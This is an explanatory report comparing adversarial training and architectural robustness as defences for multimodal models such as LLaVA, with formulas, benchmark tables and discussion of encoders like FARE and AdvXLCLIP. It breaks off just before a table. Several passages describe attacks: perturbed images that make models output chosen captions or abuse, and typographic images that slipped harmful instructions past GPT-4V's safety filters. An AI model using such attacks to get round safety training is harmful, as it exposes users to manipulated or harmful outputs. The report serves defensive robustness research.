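# Adversarial training and architectural robustness as defences for multimodal large models

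## How multimodal models read images and text, and how they are attacked

A multimodal large model is a large language model that also takes images as input, and sometimes audio or video. People use such models to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and documents, and run software agents. Researchers have studied a weakness in the networks that process images for more than a decade. Someone who knows how a network computes can alter an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, and change the output to almost anything. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In a multimodal model, a slightly altered image can change the wording of an answer, its truth, and whether the model refuses a harmful request. A cross-modal attack enters through one type of input and changes how the model handles another, or coordinates changes to both.

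This report compares two kinds of defence. Adversarial training exposes a model to attacked inputs during training so that it learns to behave correctly on them. Architectural robustness is resistance that comes from the model's design rather than from such training. Comparing the two requires knowing how a multimodal model converts an image into a form its language model can process, and which parts of that process an attacker can reach.

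### From an image and a question to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an openly released model made up of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Much of the research on attacks and defences uses its successor, LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt and asks for the colour of the shirt in one word.

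Software first crops the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The image encoder divides the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. The connector, a small two-layer network, then converts the 576 vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives the combined input as $[E_A; E_T]$: the converted image vectors $E_A$, called visual tokens, followed by the vectors $E_T$ for the words of the question. The language model processes the whole sequence and produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For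 an image $x$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the answer is

$$P_\theta(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already produced. The image has no separate channel in this design. Whoever changes the 576 visual tokens has changed the prompt.

LLaVA's makers first trained only the original version's connector, on 595,000 captioned images, and then the connector and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They kept the encoder frozen throughout. A model built this way inherits any weaknesses its encoder already had, a pattern that *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes across the field. This design also lets a defender replace the encoder with a more robust one.

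LLaVA-1.5 is an older model, but its layout is still in use. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules, with a newer encoder and a connector that merges each block of four image vectors into one. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 averages the 4,096 patch vectors of an 896-pixel image down to 256, then passes them on through a single linear layer.

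Some models use a cross-attention connector, which keeps the image out of the word sequence. *Flamingo* (2022) introduced a design that adds layers between the frozen layers of the language model, and in each added layer the text vectors draw information from the image vectors. In *NVLM*, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained cross-attention and LLaVA-style models on the same data. They found that cross-attention needed less compute for high-resolution images, while the LLaVA layout was more accurate at reading text in pictures.

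Other models use a discrete image tokenizer, which replaces each image vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called the codebook. The image becomes a sequence of code numbers, much as a sentence is a sequence of words. Meta's Chameleon model turns a 512×512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens this way (*MoMa*, 2024). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) still uses this approach, putting text, image and audio tokens into one shared vocabulary.

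### The attack as a search

Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability:

$$L(\theta; x, q, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q).$$

An attacker pushes the same quantity up. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use the standard form of the problem:

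$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta; x+\delta, q, y).$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation the attacker adds to the image, with one number for each colour value. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest of those numbers, ignoring sign. The constraint therefore limits how much each colour value can change, but lets the attacker change all of them at once. A 336 × 336 pixel image with three colour values per pixel has 338,688 such values.

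The cap $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models rescale it to between 0 and 1, which is why papers write the budget as a fraction of 255. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps in either direction, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. With a budget of 1/255, the range is only 119 to 121.

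An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a small increase in each colour value. The attacker moves all the values in the damaging direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Auto-PGD, or APGD, is a standard version of this attack that adjusts its step size automatically. Stopping after too few steps can make a model look more robust than it is. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Flamingo, with a budget of 1/255 on 100 photographs. The captions scored 73.88 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, after one step, 19.39 after 100 steps, and 7.49 after 5,000 steps.

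That attack is untargeted, so any wrong output counts as a success. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker picks the output and minimises the loss for that text instead. Schlarmann and Hein got their chosen text into 12% of captions with 100 steps and 83% with 5,000.

Attacks are harder to optimise over words than over pixels, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. Raising a colour value from 120 to 121 changes the loss slightly, and many such changes can add up to a successful attack, but there is no word partway between "shirt" and "skirt". A gradient can still show which way to move a word's vector to improve the attack. Usually no word has the resulting vector, so the attacker has to substitute a real word and check the effect.

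Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested how often automated text attacks miss inputs that are known to work. They built cases for GPT-2, an older language model, in which exhaustive search had already found a text that produced the desired output. They then ran two automated attacks on the same cases. The better one solved 11.1% and the other 3.1%, rising to only 30.6% and 9.5% when the attacks could use ten times as many tokens. These results show that an attack can fail even when the model is vulnerable. When the team instead searched over image pixels to attack LLaVA and similar models, every attempt produced the targeted toxic output. The text and image results are not a controlled comparison, since the models differ and the image attack had practically no limit on how much it could change the pixels. Stronger text attacks have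 also appeared since 2023.

### Five kinds of attack

Attacks differ in which inputs they change, and researchers have studied some inputs more than others. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video, and the other seven cover attacks that use only non-visual inputs.

Faint pixel changes stay within a small budget, typically 1/255 to 8/255. The victim is usually an honest user who opens a picture someone else has tampered with, sees nothing odd, and trusts the model's answer. Schlarmann and Hein made OpenFlamingo caption ordinary photographs with "Please reset your password" in about 52% of cases at a budget of 1/255, and in all cases at 4/255. The model produced a longer target caption, a false sentence about vaccine side effects, in 4% of cases at the smaller budget and 84% at the larger.

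Some attacks set no limit on how much an image can be changed. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious third party, who may need to hide the attack, from a malicious user, who wants the model to break its own rules and has no need to hide it. Their attack images began as random noise. One model responded with polite disappointment when asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, but produced a stream of abuse when shown such an image. Other attacks change only a small part of the image. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) altered 7 of an image's 577 patches, about 1.2% of it, and got captioning models to output chosen captions 94–96% of the time, using a change that works across images.

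In a text attack, the attacker leaves the image unchanged and swaps or adds words so that the model gives a different answer or answers a request it would otherwise refuse. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the altered sentence still looks plausible to a person. Epsilon, the limit on how much an image may be changed, has no clean counterpart for text. One can count changed tokens, as Carlini and colleagues did when they allowed up to thirty, but changing a single token may preserve a question's meaning or reverse it.

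A typographic attack places writing inside an image and needs no gradients. A false label can mislead a model about the object that carries it, and a written instruction can compete with the user's own. A harmful request that the model would refuse as typed text may succeed as a picture of text, because developers have usually done most of their safety training on typed text. Jiang and colleagues cite a case in which harmful instructions in typographic images got past the safety filters of GPT-4V, an early image-reading model from OpenAI. Black letters on a white wall change colour values by nearly the full 255, far beyond any budget in the literature on faint pixel changes, so a defence that holds at 8/255 is not guaranteed to stop them.

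Coordinated changes alter image and text together, each with a budget of its own:

$$\max_{\|\delta_x\| \le \varepsilon_x,\; \|\delta_q\| \le \varepsilon_q} L(\theta; x+\delta_x, q+\delta_q, y).$$

For text, the plus sign means replacing tokens or shifting their vectors. The harm can come from the combination of image and text, in which case a filter that checks each separately passes both. Jain and colleagues report work in which changing image and text together is more effective than attacking either one alone.

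A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaking is a goal rather than a sixth kind of attack, and attackers have pursued it using all five kinds.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can with an openly released model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, or attack a similar public model and reuse the same attack on the target. In the survey by Jain and colleagues, 36 studies assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access; the rest assume partial or mixed access. White-box tests are the stricter measure of a defence because they show what a well-informed attacker can do.

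An attacker can sometimes succeed without access to the whole model, because commercial and open models often share components. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) made a language model output a caption of their choosing by attacking only the image tokenizer that feeds it. They did not need access to the language model, which in such systems has ten to a hundred times as many parameters as the tokenizer.

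An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. Malik and colleagues show why this matters. When they added random noise to every image before an unprotected LLaVA processed it, scores under attack rose from near zero to levels comparable with those of adversarially trained models. The gain held against an attacker who expected noise and averaged over many noisy copies, but they report that it did not hold against a fully white-box adaptive attacker. They call their setting black-box because the attacker does not know the particular noise. However, the attacker has the model's weights, so by the usual definition this is a white-box attack that is not fully adaptive.

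### How researchers keep score

Robustness studies normally report a clean score, for unaltered inputs, and an attacked score, for inputs altered by an attacker. A defence can fail on either. For example, a model that ignored images altogether would be unaffected by tampered ones, but it would score poorly on clean inputs where the answer depends on the image.

CIDEr, the usual measure for captions, counts the word sequences that a generated caption shares with human captions and gives rare ones more weight. Scores start at zero and have no fixed maximum, and good models exceed 100. As a baseline for low scores, Schlarmann and Hein randomly paired 1,000 human captions with the wrong photographs and got an average of about 3. In their main test, attacks at 4/255 lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 84.01 to 1.69, which is below that baseline.

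For questions, the measure is accuracy, the percentage of the model's answers that match human answers. Malik and colleagues tested an undefended model, LLaVA-1.5 with its ordinary CLIP encoder. A single APGD attack at 4/255 cut its CIDEr score on COCO, a standard set of photographs, from 121.30 to 12.86, and its accuracy on the question set VQAv2 from 75.46% to 28.40%. APGD-Ensemble, a stronger attack, cut accuracy to zero at 8/255.

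Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output, so a higher rate is worse for the defender. The rate depends on how researchers define success. Schlarmann and Hein required the exact target sentence to appear in the caption. In their text experiments, Carlini and colleagues counted any output containing a listed toxic word as a success, including one in which the chatbot swore at the user and then explained that it was joking.

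### Two families of defence

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta; x+\delta, q, y) \Big].$$

The inner part of the formula is the attack described earlier, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the attacked images. For each batch of examples, the trainer searches for damaging perturbations against the current model and then updates the model on the results, so training takes a lot of compute. The method can be applied to the whole model, as in this formula, or to the image encoder alone with a loss suited to it. An encoder trained this way is called a robust encoder.

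Architectural robustness is a looser idea. A codebook might absorb small shifts, for instance, or some encoder or connector might pass on less of the damage. The evidence is hard to interpret because models that differ in design nearly always differ in training too. Carlini and colleagues wrote that small design decisions make as much as a tenfold difference to how easily a model can be attacked, but the average distortions they list differ by a factor of only three to five. Of the models they tested, LLaVA could be attacked with the smallest image changes. The models had different encoders, connectors and training data, so these differences can't be attributed to architecture or training alone.

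A design may remove the weakness, so that no damaging perturbation exists within the budget, or it may only hide the gradient, so that such perturbations exist but the usual search misses them. Discrete tokens can hide the gradient because each image vector is rounded to a codebook entry. Within the region around an entry, a small change to the vector does not change the token, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and is no use to an attack that relies on it. Yet near the edge of a region, a tiny change can switch the token. Bhagwatkar and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the vectors before the rounding, or by computing gradients as though there were no rounding.

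The same problem arose earlier in image classification, where *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts the causes into steps that cannot be differentiated, randomness, and long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that one warning sign is a defence that stops white-box attacks but not black-box ones, since extra knowledge should never make an attacker weaker. Researchers later treated passing a checklist of five such signs as sufficient evidence that a defence did not hide gradients, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the signs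 miss some cases. A claim of architectural robustness is therefore about as reliable as the best attack designed against that particular architecture.

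## Adversarial training of the image encoder

Most defenders have started with the image encoder, which is far smaller than the language model and common to several multimodal models. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP ViT-L/14, so one robust encoder can serve both. The methods below differ mainly in what they require the encoder to do under attack.

### One round of training

FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), is the easiest method to follow. CLIP produces a vector for each image patch and another for the whole image, and it compares the whole-image vector with captions. FARE starts with two copies of the encoder: a frozen one, which outputs the original vectors $\phi_0(x)$, and one that changes during training, $\phi$.

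For each photograph $x$, the frozen copy first computes the vector of the clean image. The trainer then plays the attacker and searches, in ten gradient steps, for a perturbation within the budget that pushes the other copy's vector as far as possible from that clean vector. The squared distance between the two is the loss. Finally the trainer adjusts the weights of $\phi$ to shrink the distance and moves on to the next batch. In one line:

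$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x_i+\delta) - \phi_0(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

The method needs no captions or labels. Schlarmann and colleagues ran it for two passes over ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using roughly 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. The loss acts on the whole-image vector, whereas LLaVA takes the 576 patch vectors as input, but tests in LLaVA show that much of the protection carries over to them.

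### TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, came before FARE and uses labels. It relies on CLIP's ability to sort images into classes it never trained on, known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector points in the direction closest to the image vector. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when they point the same way. If $\psi(t_k)$ is the text vector for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

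$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}.$$

The attacker raises this loss by turning the image vector towards a wrong class, and the trainer lowers it by turning the vector back.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two faults in the loss. First, it uses only the ImageNet class names, so training can blur any distinction that ImageNet does not make. Second, it depends only on the directions of vectors, not their lengths. Training could double a vector's length without changing the loss, but this would change the input to a language model that uses the vector.

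Figures in *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) show the first fault. TeCoA training at a budget of 2/255 raised CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 75.5% to 80.1%, but lowered it from 77.9% to 50.2% on a dataset of car models. FARE at the same budget scored 74.5% on ImageNet and 70.5% on the car dataset.

FARE avoids both faults because the original vector specifies a length as well as a direction and doesn't depend on any list of classes. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if fine-tuning moves an image's vector by a distance $d$, its cosine with any text vector changes by at most $2d$ divided by the vector's original length. For example, if a vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, the cosine changes by at most 0.1.

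If the new encoder gives clean images nearly the same vectors as the original, it can replace the original in LLaVA without retraining the connector or language model. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped encoders in LLaVA and averaged the scores on two captioning and two question-answering sets. The averages mix CIDEr points with percentages, so they are good only for ranking. On clean images, ordinary CLIP averaged 76.2, TeCoA 55.2 and FARE 65.0. Under attack at 4/255, the averages were 1.0, 24.0 and 26.3. TeCoA and FARE were trained at 4/255 for these results. Training FARE at 2/255 instead raised its clean average to 71.1 but lowered its attacked average to 20.1.

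Sim-CLIP does without the frozen copy. As Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, set it out, the same encoder processes the clean image and the attacked image, giving vectors $R_c$ and $R_p$, and training raises the cosine between them. Left at that, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every image the same vector. To prevent this, the loss treats one vector as a constant while training moves the other, and then swaps the roles:

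$$L_{\text{Sim}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(R_p, \text{const}(R_c)) + \cos(R_c, \text{const}(R_p))\big].$$

Hossain and Imteaj count it as a benefit that the training ends up "effectively obfuscating gradients", but the poor record of earlier defences that hid their gradients makes this a cause for concern. They report no measurement of how much of the protection comes from the obfuscation.

### AdPO and dual fine-tuning

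TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP all train the encoder with a loss computed from its vectors. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the loss on a language model's output. It adapts preference optimization, a method for fine-tuning language models that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

They first attach the encoder to a small language model of 450 million parameters, because running a full-size one inside the training loop would cost too much. They attack each image as FARE does, by pushing its vector away from the original. Then they ask the model what each picture shows. The description of the clean image becomes the preferred answer $y^+$, and the description of the attacked image becomes the rejected answer $y^-$. The loss has two parts:

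$$L_P = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x+\delta)}\right), \qquad L_A = -\log \pi(y^+ \mid x+\delta).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first part makes the good description more likely for the clean image and the bad one less likely for the attacked image. Liu and colleagues found that this preserved clean performance but added little robustness, so the second part trains the model directly to give the good description for the attacked image. Only the encoder's weights change, so the trained encoder can be used in the full-size LLaVA.

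There, with training at 4/255, AdPO scored 109.2 CIDEr on clean COCO photographs, compared with 102.4 for FARE, and 47.8 compared with 40.9 under attack at 4/255. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, AdPO was ahead on clean images (30.0% to 27.6%) and slightly behind on attacked ones (10.1% to 10.9%). Liu and colleagues took the FARE scores from Schlarmann and colleagues' published results, so the margin is reliable only to the extent that the two teams' attacks match. Malik and colleagues later tested both encoders with APGD-Ensemble. AdPO still scored higher, but they judged the two to be similarly limited.

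The dual fine-tuning method, DAFT, dates from July 2026. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, keep FARE's distance to the original vector and add a second loss that uses full captions where TeCoA used class names. For an attacked image $x_a$ with its true caption $t^+$, they look through the other captions in the batch and pick the one that CLIP finds most similar to the attacked image, $t^-$. Training then minimises

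$$\max\big(0,\; \cos(\phi(x_a), \psi(t^-)) - \cos(\phi(x_a), \psi(t^+)) + 0.2\big) + 0.5\,\|\phi(x_a) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The first term falls to zero once the true caption beats the wrong one by 0.2. Using the least similar caption in the batch as the wrong one reduced the average attacked caption score from 41.5 to 6.7, presumably because the encoder could learn almost nothing from such an easy contrast.

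Wang and colleagues also trained the same ViT-L/14 encoder on the same COCO photographs with each method, then placed each trained encoder in LLaVA without further training. Architecture and data are constant, so the differences below come from the training objective. The scores are averages under attack at 2/255.

| Training objective | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels and distance to CLIP | 26.3 | 25.9 |
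| Captions only | 30.1 | 24.2 |
| Distance to CLIP only (FARE) | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| Captions and distance to CLIP (DAFT) | 41.5 | 30.1 |

Captions work much better than class labels, but on this amount of data they improve only a little on the distance term alone. DAFT's lead over FARE remains about as small at 8/255 (20.6 CIDEr against 18.8), and it comes with somewhat lower clean performance (80.8 against 82.7).

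### The case against staying near CLIP

AdPO and DAFT each improve on FARE by a few points. Malik and colleagues argue that the gains are small because the new vectors must stay compatible with CLIP's, which limits robustness however good the fine-tuning loss is. They do not derive this limit mathematically, but infer it from the much better results of encoders without the requirement. They count Sim-CLIP among the constrained methods, although its loss contains no term for the original vectors. Sim-CLIP stays near CLIP only because its fine-tuning starts from CLIP and is short.

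*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that adversarial fine-tuning on a classification dataset weakens CLIP's image encoder and limits how well its robustness carries over to other images. It attributes this to the training data, which differ too much from the more than 400 million image-text pairs on which CLIP was originally trained.

The alternative is to make the encoder robust from the start. AdvXL is a family of encoders that were adversarially trained on web-scale collections of images and captions, and then on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP is the same family without the ImageNet stage. These encoders do not reproduce CLIP's vectors, so LLaVA cannot use them until its connector and language model have been trained on them. This training takes a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues wanted a way to tell beforehand, with little compute, which encoders were worth it.

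Their test asks whether a single matrix can translate an encoder's vectors into CLIP's. Given a robust encoder $\phi_r$ and CLIP's encoder $\phi_c$, they learn the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(1 - \cos(\phi_c(x_i),\, W\phi_r(x_i))\big)$$

over batches of $B$ images, leaving both encoders untouched. A linear map can rotate and stretch the space of vectors, but it cannot add a distinction that the encoder never made. After this step they can compare the translated vectors with CLIP's text vectors, so they run zero-shot classification on several datasets while attacking the images at 1/255. Accuracy under attack is the prediction of how well the encoder will do in LLaVA.

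The two AdvXL encoders kept much of CLIP's zero-shot ability under this attack. Four encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did poorly. One was ViT-B/16, a smaller relative of CLIP's encoder, and the other three were convolutional networks, an older design.

The test is sensible, but it favours the AdvXL encoders. They were trained against a frozen CLIP text encoder, as Malik and colleagues note, so their vectors had already been shaped by CLIP's text vectors before the map was fitted. There is also little evidence on how well the test predicts LLaVA results, because Malik and colleagues report these for only three of the six robust encoders it ranked, two that scored well and one that scored badly.

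### Results in LLaVA

The main comparison uses 500 images from each of two captioning sets (COCO and Flickr30k) and four question sets. The attack is APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. FARE and Sim-CLIP are the versions trained at 4/255, which Malik and colleagues retrained at 336 pixels to match LLaVA-1.5's image size.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
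|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L keeps 43% of its clean caption score under this attack, compared with 15% for FARE. This gap is much wider than any among the fine-tuning methods, and AdvXLCLIP-L also does better than FARE on clean images. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, averages 100.0 on clean captions, level with ordinary CLIP, and 44.2 on attacked ones. Even so, the attack cuts caption scores by more than half and question-answering accuracy by about half.

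Targeted attacks are easier to stop. At a budget of 4/255, Liu and colleagues made LLaVA output their chosen sentence in every attempt when it used ordinary CLIP, and in none of 100 attempts when it used FARE. At 8/255, *Double Visual Defense* reports that attacks with 5,000 steps succeeded against FARE in only 1.7% of attempts, while Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps and found that the attacks largely succeeded. The two teams also used different target sentences, so the extra steps may not fully explain the difference. At 16/255, *Double Visual Defense* reports a 65% success rate against FARE.

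A low attack success rate can also make a poor model look robust. At 16/255, 26.7% of attacks on TeCoA succeeded, a lower rate than for FARE. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because a TeCoA-based LLaVA tends to write captions that have little to do with the image, whether or not it has been attacked.

### How far the results support image-text pretraining

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial pretraining on images together with text is the critical factor. Their comparison controls for the encoder's architecture. AdvXLCLIP-L uses the same ViT-L/14 as CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP, so the encoder's design and size cannot explain its lead. The explanation must then lie in training, which differs in at least three ways.

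One difference is the amount of training data. FARE trained on two passes over ImageNet, or about 2.6 million images, while AdvXLCLIP trained on a web-scale collection. Another is the objective, since FARE pulls vectors back to their original positions and AdvXLCLIP matches attacked images with captions. The third is how LLaVA was trained. Malik and colleagues treat FARE and Sim-CLIP as plug-and-play encoders, whereas LLaVA's connector and language model trained on the vectors of the AdvXL and AdvXLCLIP encoders. Training LLaVA on FARE's vectors might close some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the ViT-B/16 version had the same benefit and still did worse than FARE.

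Malik and colleagues use ViT-B/16 to argue that scale without text is not enough. But ViT-B/16 is a smaller network, and its adversarial training used only ImageNet, so it can't show what scale does without text. That would require an encoder adversarially trained on billions of images without text. The comparison doesn't include such an encoder, so the results are equally consistent with text mattering and with any sufficiently large and varied image collection being enough.

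In DAFT's ablation, which kept the data fixed at the COCO photographs, training on captions alone gave worse results than staying near CLIP. So matching attacked images with text is not enough on a small dataset, and any benefit AdvXLCLIP gets from text probably depends on scale too.

One pair of encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H, comes close to a controlled test. They share their pretraining, and only AdvXL-H then went through adversarial training with ImageNet labels. Its captioning score under attack is 32.9, compared with 44.2 for AdvXLCLIP-H. This is good evidence that narrow, label-based training reduces the robustness an encoder already has, which agrees with TeCoA's results and the argument of *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. The comparison doesn't show whether the earlier, larger training stage needed captions.

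*Double Visual Defense* is a second example of web-scale adversarial training. Its encoder, ΔCLIP, was trained from scratch on attacked images from DataComp-1B, a web collection of captioned images. It processed about 5.8 billion samples in all, more than two thousand times as many as FARE. To save computing, most of the training used small images of 112 pixels a side, with 224 and then 336 pixels at the end. Training still took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

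In LLaVA, ΔCLIP scored 120.1 CIDEr on clean COCO images and 76.4 under attack at 8/255, while FARE scored 106.8 and 30.4. These results agree in direction with those of Malik and colleagues, but the comparison is less controlled. ΔCLIP is a larger network than FARE's, and the last stage of its training used the same 8/255 budget as the test, whereas FARE was trained at 4/255. Wang and colleagues also train LLaVA itself on attacked images as a second defence, but these scores are for the encoder alone.

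### The cost on clean images

Average scores hide which tests a robust encoder does worse on. Malik and colleagues give clean scores for each test, in CIDEr for the first two rows and per cent for the rest. OKVQA questions need outside knowledge, and VizWiz uses photographs and questions from blind people.

| Test | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXL-H | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 121.3 | 108.7 | 106.8 | 106.3 | 120.3 |
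| Flickr30k | 79.4 | 66.4 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 71.9 |
| VQAv2 | 75.5 | 67.1 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| OKVQA | 56.3 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 53.8 |
| VizWiz | 43.6 | 43.7 | 42.5 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| TextVQA | 42.9 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 21.0 | 39.0 |

On unattacked images, FARE lowers scores by about a tenth on COCO and VQAv2 and doesn't lower them on VizWiz. On TextVQA, FARE lowers the score by more than a quarter and Sim-CLIP by over 40%. Someone who installs one of these encoders to protect a system that reads receipts or street signs would notice the drop in ordinary use.

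The robust encoders also make LLaVA more likely to report things that are not in the picture. On POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is present, the average F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L.

The loss of reading ability seems to come more from narrow training than from robustness itself. AdvXLCLIP-H scores 42.3% on clean TextVQA images, almost the same as CLIP, while AdvXL-H, which has an extra ImageNet training stage, scores half that. ImageNet's labels name objects, which an encoder can learn to recognise without reading, so it probably loses the skill during fine-tuning. Training on COCO photographs also reduced reading ability. When Wang and colleagues trained FARE on them, TextVQA accuracy fell from 45.3% to 26.4%, and DAFT scored only 25.2% despite its use of captions. ΔCLIP, like AdvXLCLIP-H,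 suggests that a robust encoder can still read well. At matching image resolution, LLaVA scored 45.1% with ΔCLIP and 46.1% with ordinary CLIP.

Models still read text in images poorly under attack with every encoder. APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 reduces TextVQA accuracy to 5.7% with FARE, 16.4% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 17.8% with AdvXLCLIP-H.

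## Adversarial training of the whole model on attacked images

A robust encoder protects the vectors that the language model receives, but someone attacking LLaVA usually wants to change the answer. An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients from the answer back through the language model, connector and encoder to the pixels. Adversarial training of the whole model creates its training attacks in the same way, so the connector and language model can learn to answer correctly despite any distortion that gets past the encoder.

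Malik and colleagues use the min-max objective given earlier, but leave the encoder's weights $\phi$ fixed and train only $w$, the weights of the connector and the language model:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\phi, w; x+\delta, q, y) \Big].$$

The search for a damaging perturbation still uses gradients through the full model, encoder included.

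### One training step in LLaVA

Malik and colleagues normally attack the images only during instruction tuning, the second stage of LLaVA's training, with a budget of 4/255 and three gradient steps per image. They use LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model and train it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small matrices to add to them.

The reference answer for the photograph of the man in the yellow shirt is "yellow". If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, the loss is 0.11. The trainer then takes three gradient steps on the image to raise this loss, which leaves a colour value that started at 120 between 116 and 124. The probability of "yellow" might now be 0.05, a loss of 3.0.

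The attack has changed only the pixels. The trainer now keeps the altered image fixed and adjusts the connector and the LoRA matrices to make "yellow" more probable. For the next batch, it computes a new attack against the updated model.

Each attack step needs one forward pass through the model and one backward pass to the pixels. This takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so adding three attack steps roughly quadruples the total. The training must also be repeated for every new model or task, which is why Wang and colleagues trained only the encoder in DAFT.

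Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, reuse adversarial fine-tuning across tasks in robot policies, which are multimodal models that output movements. They average and rescale the weight changes from adversarial fine-tuning on some tasks, then add the result to the image encoder of a policy for a different task. In trials with a physical robot, this raised the average success rate against printed adversarial patches from 20.3% to 45.8%.

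### Starting from ordinary CLIP

Malik and colleagues tried the method on LLaVA with two encoders of the same architecture, ordinary CLIP and the robust AdvXLCLIP-L. Each cell below gives the average CIDEr score for captions, then the average question-answering accuracy in per cent.

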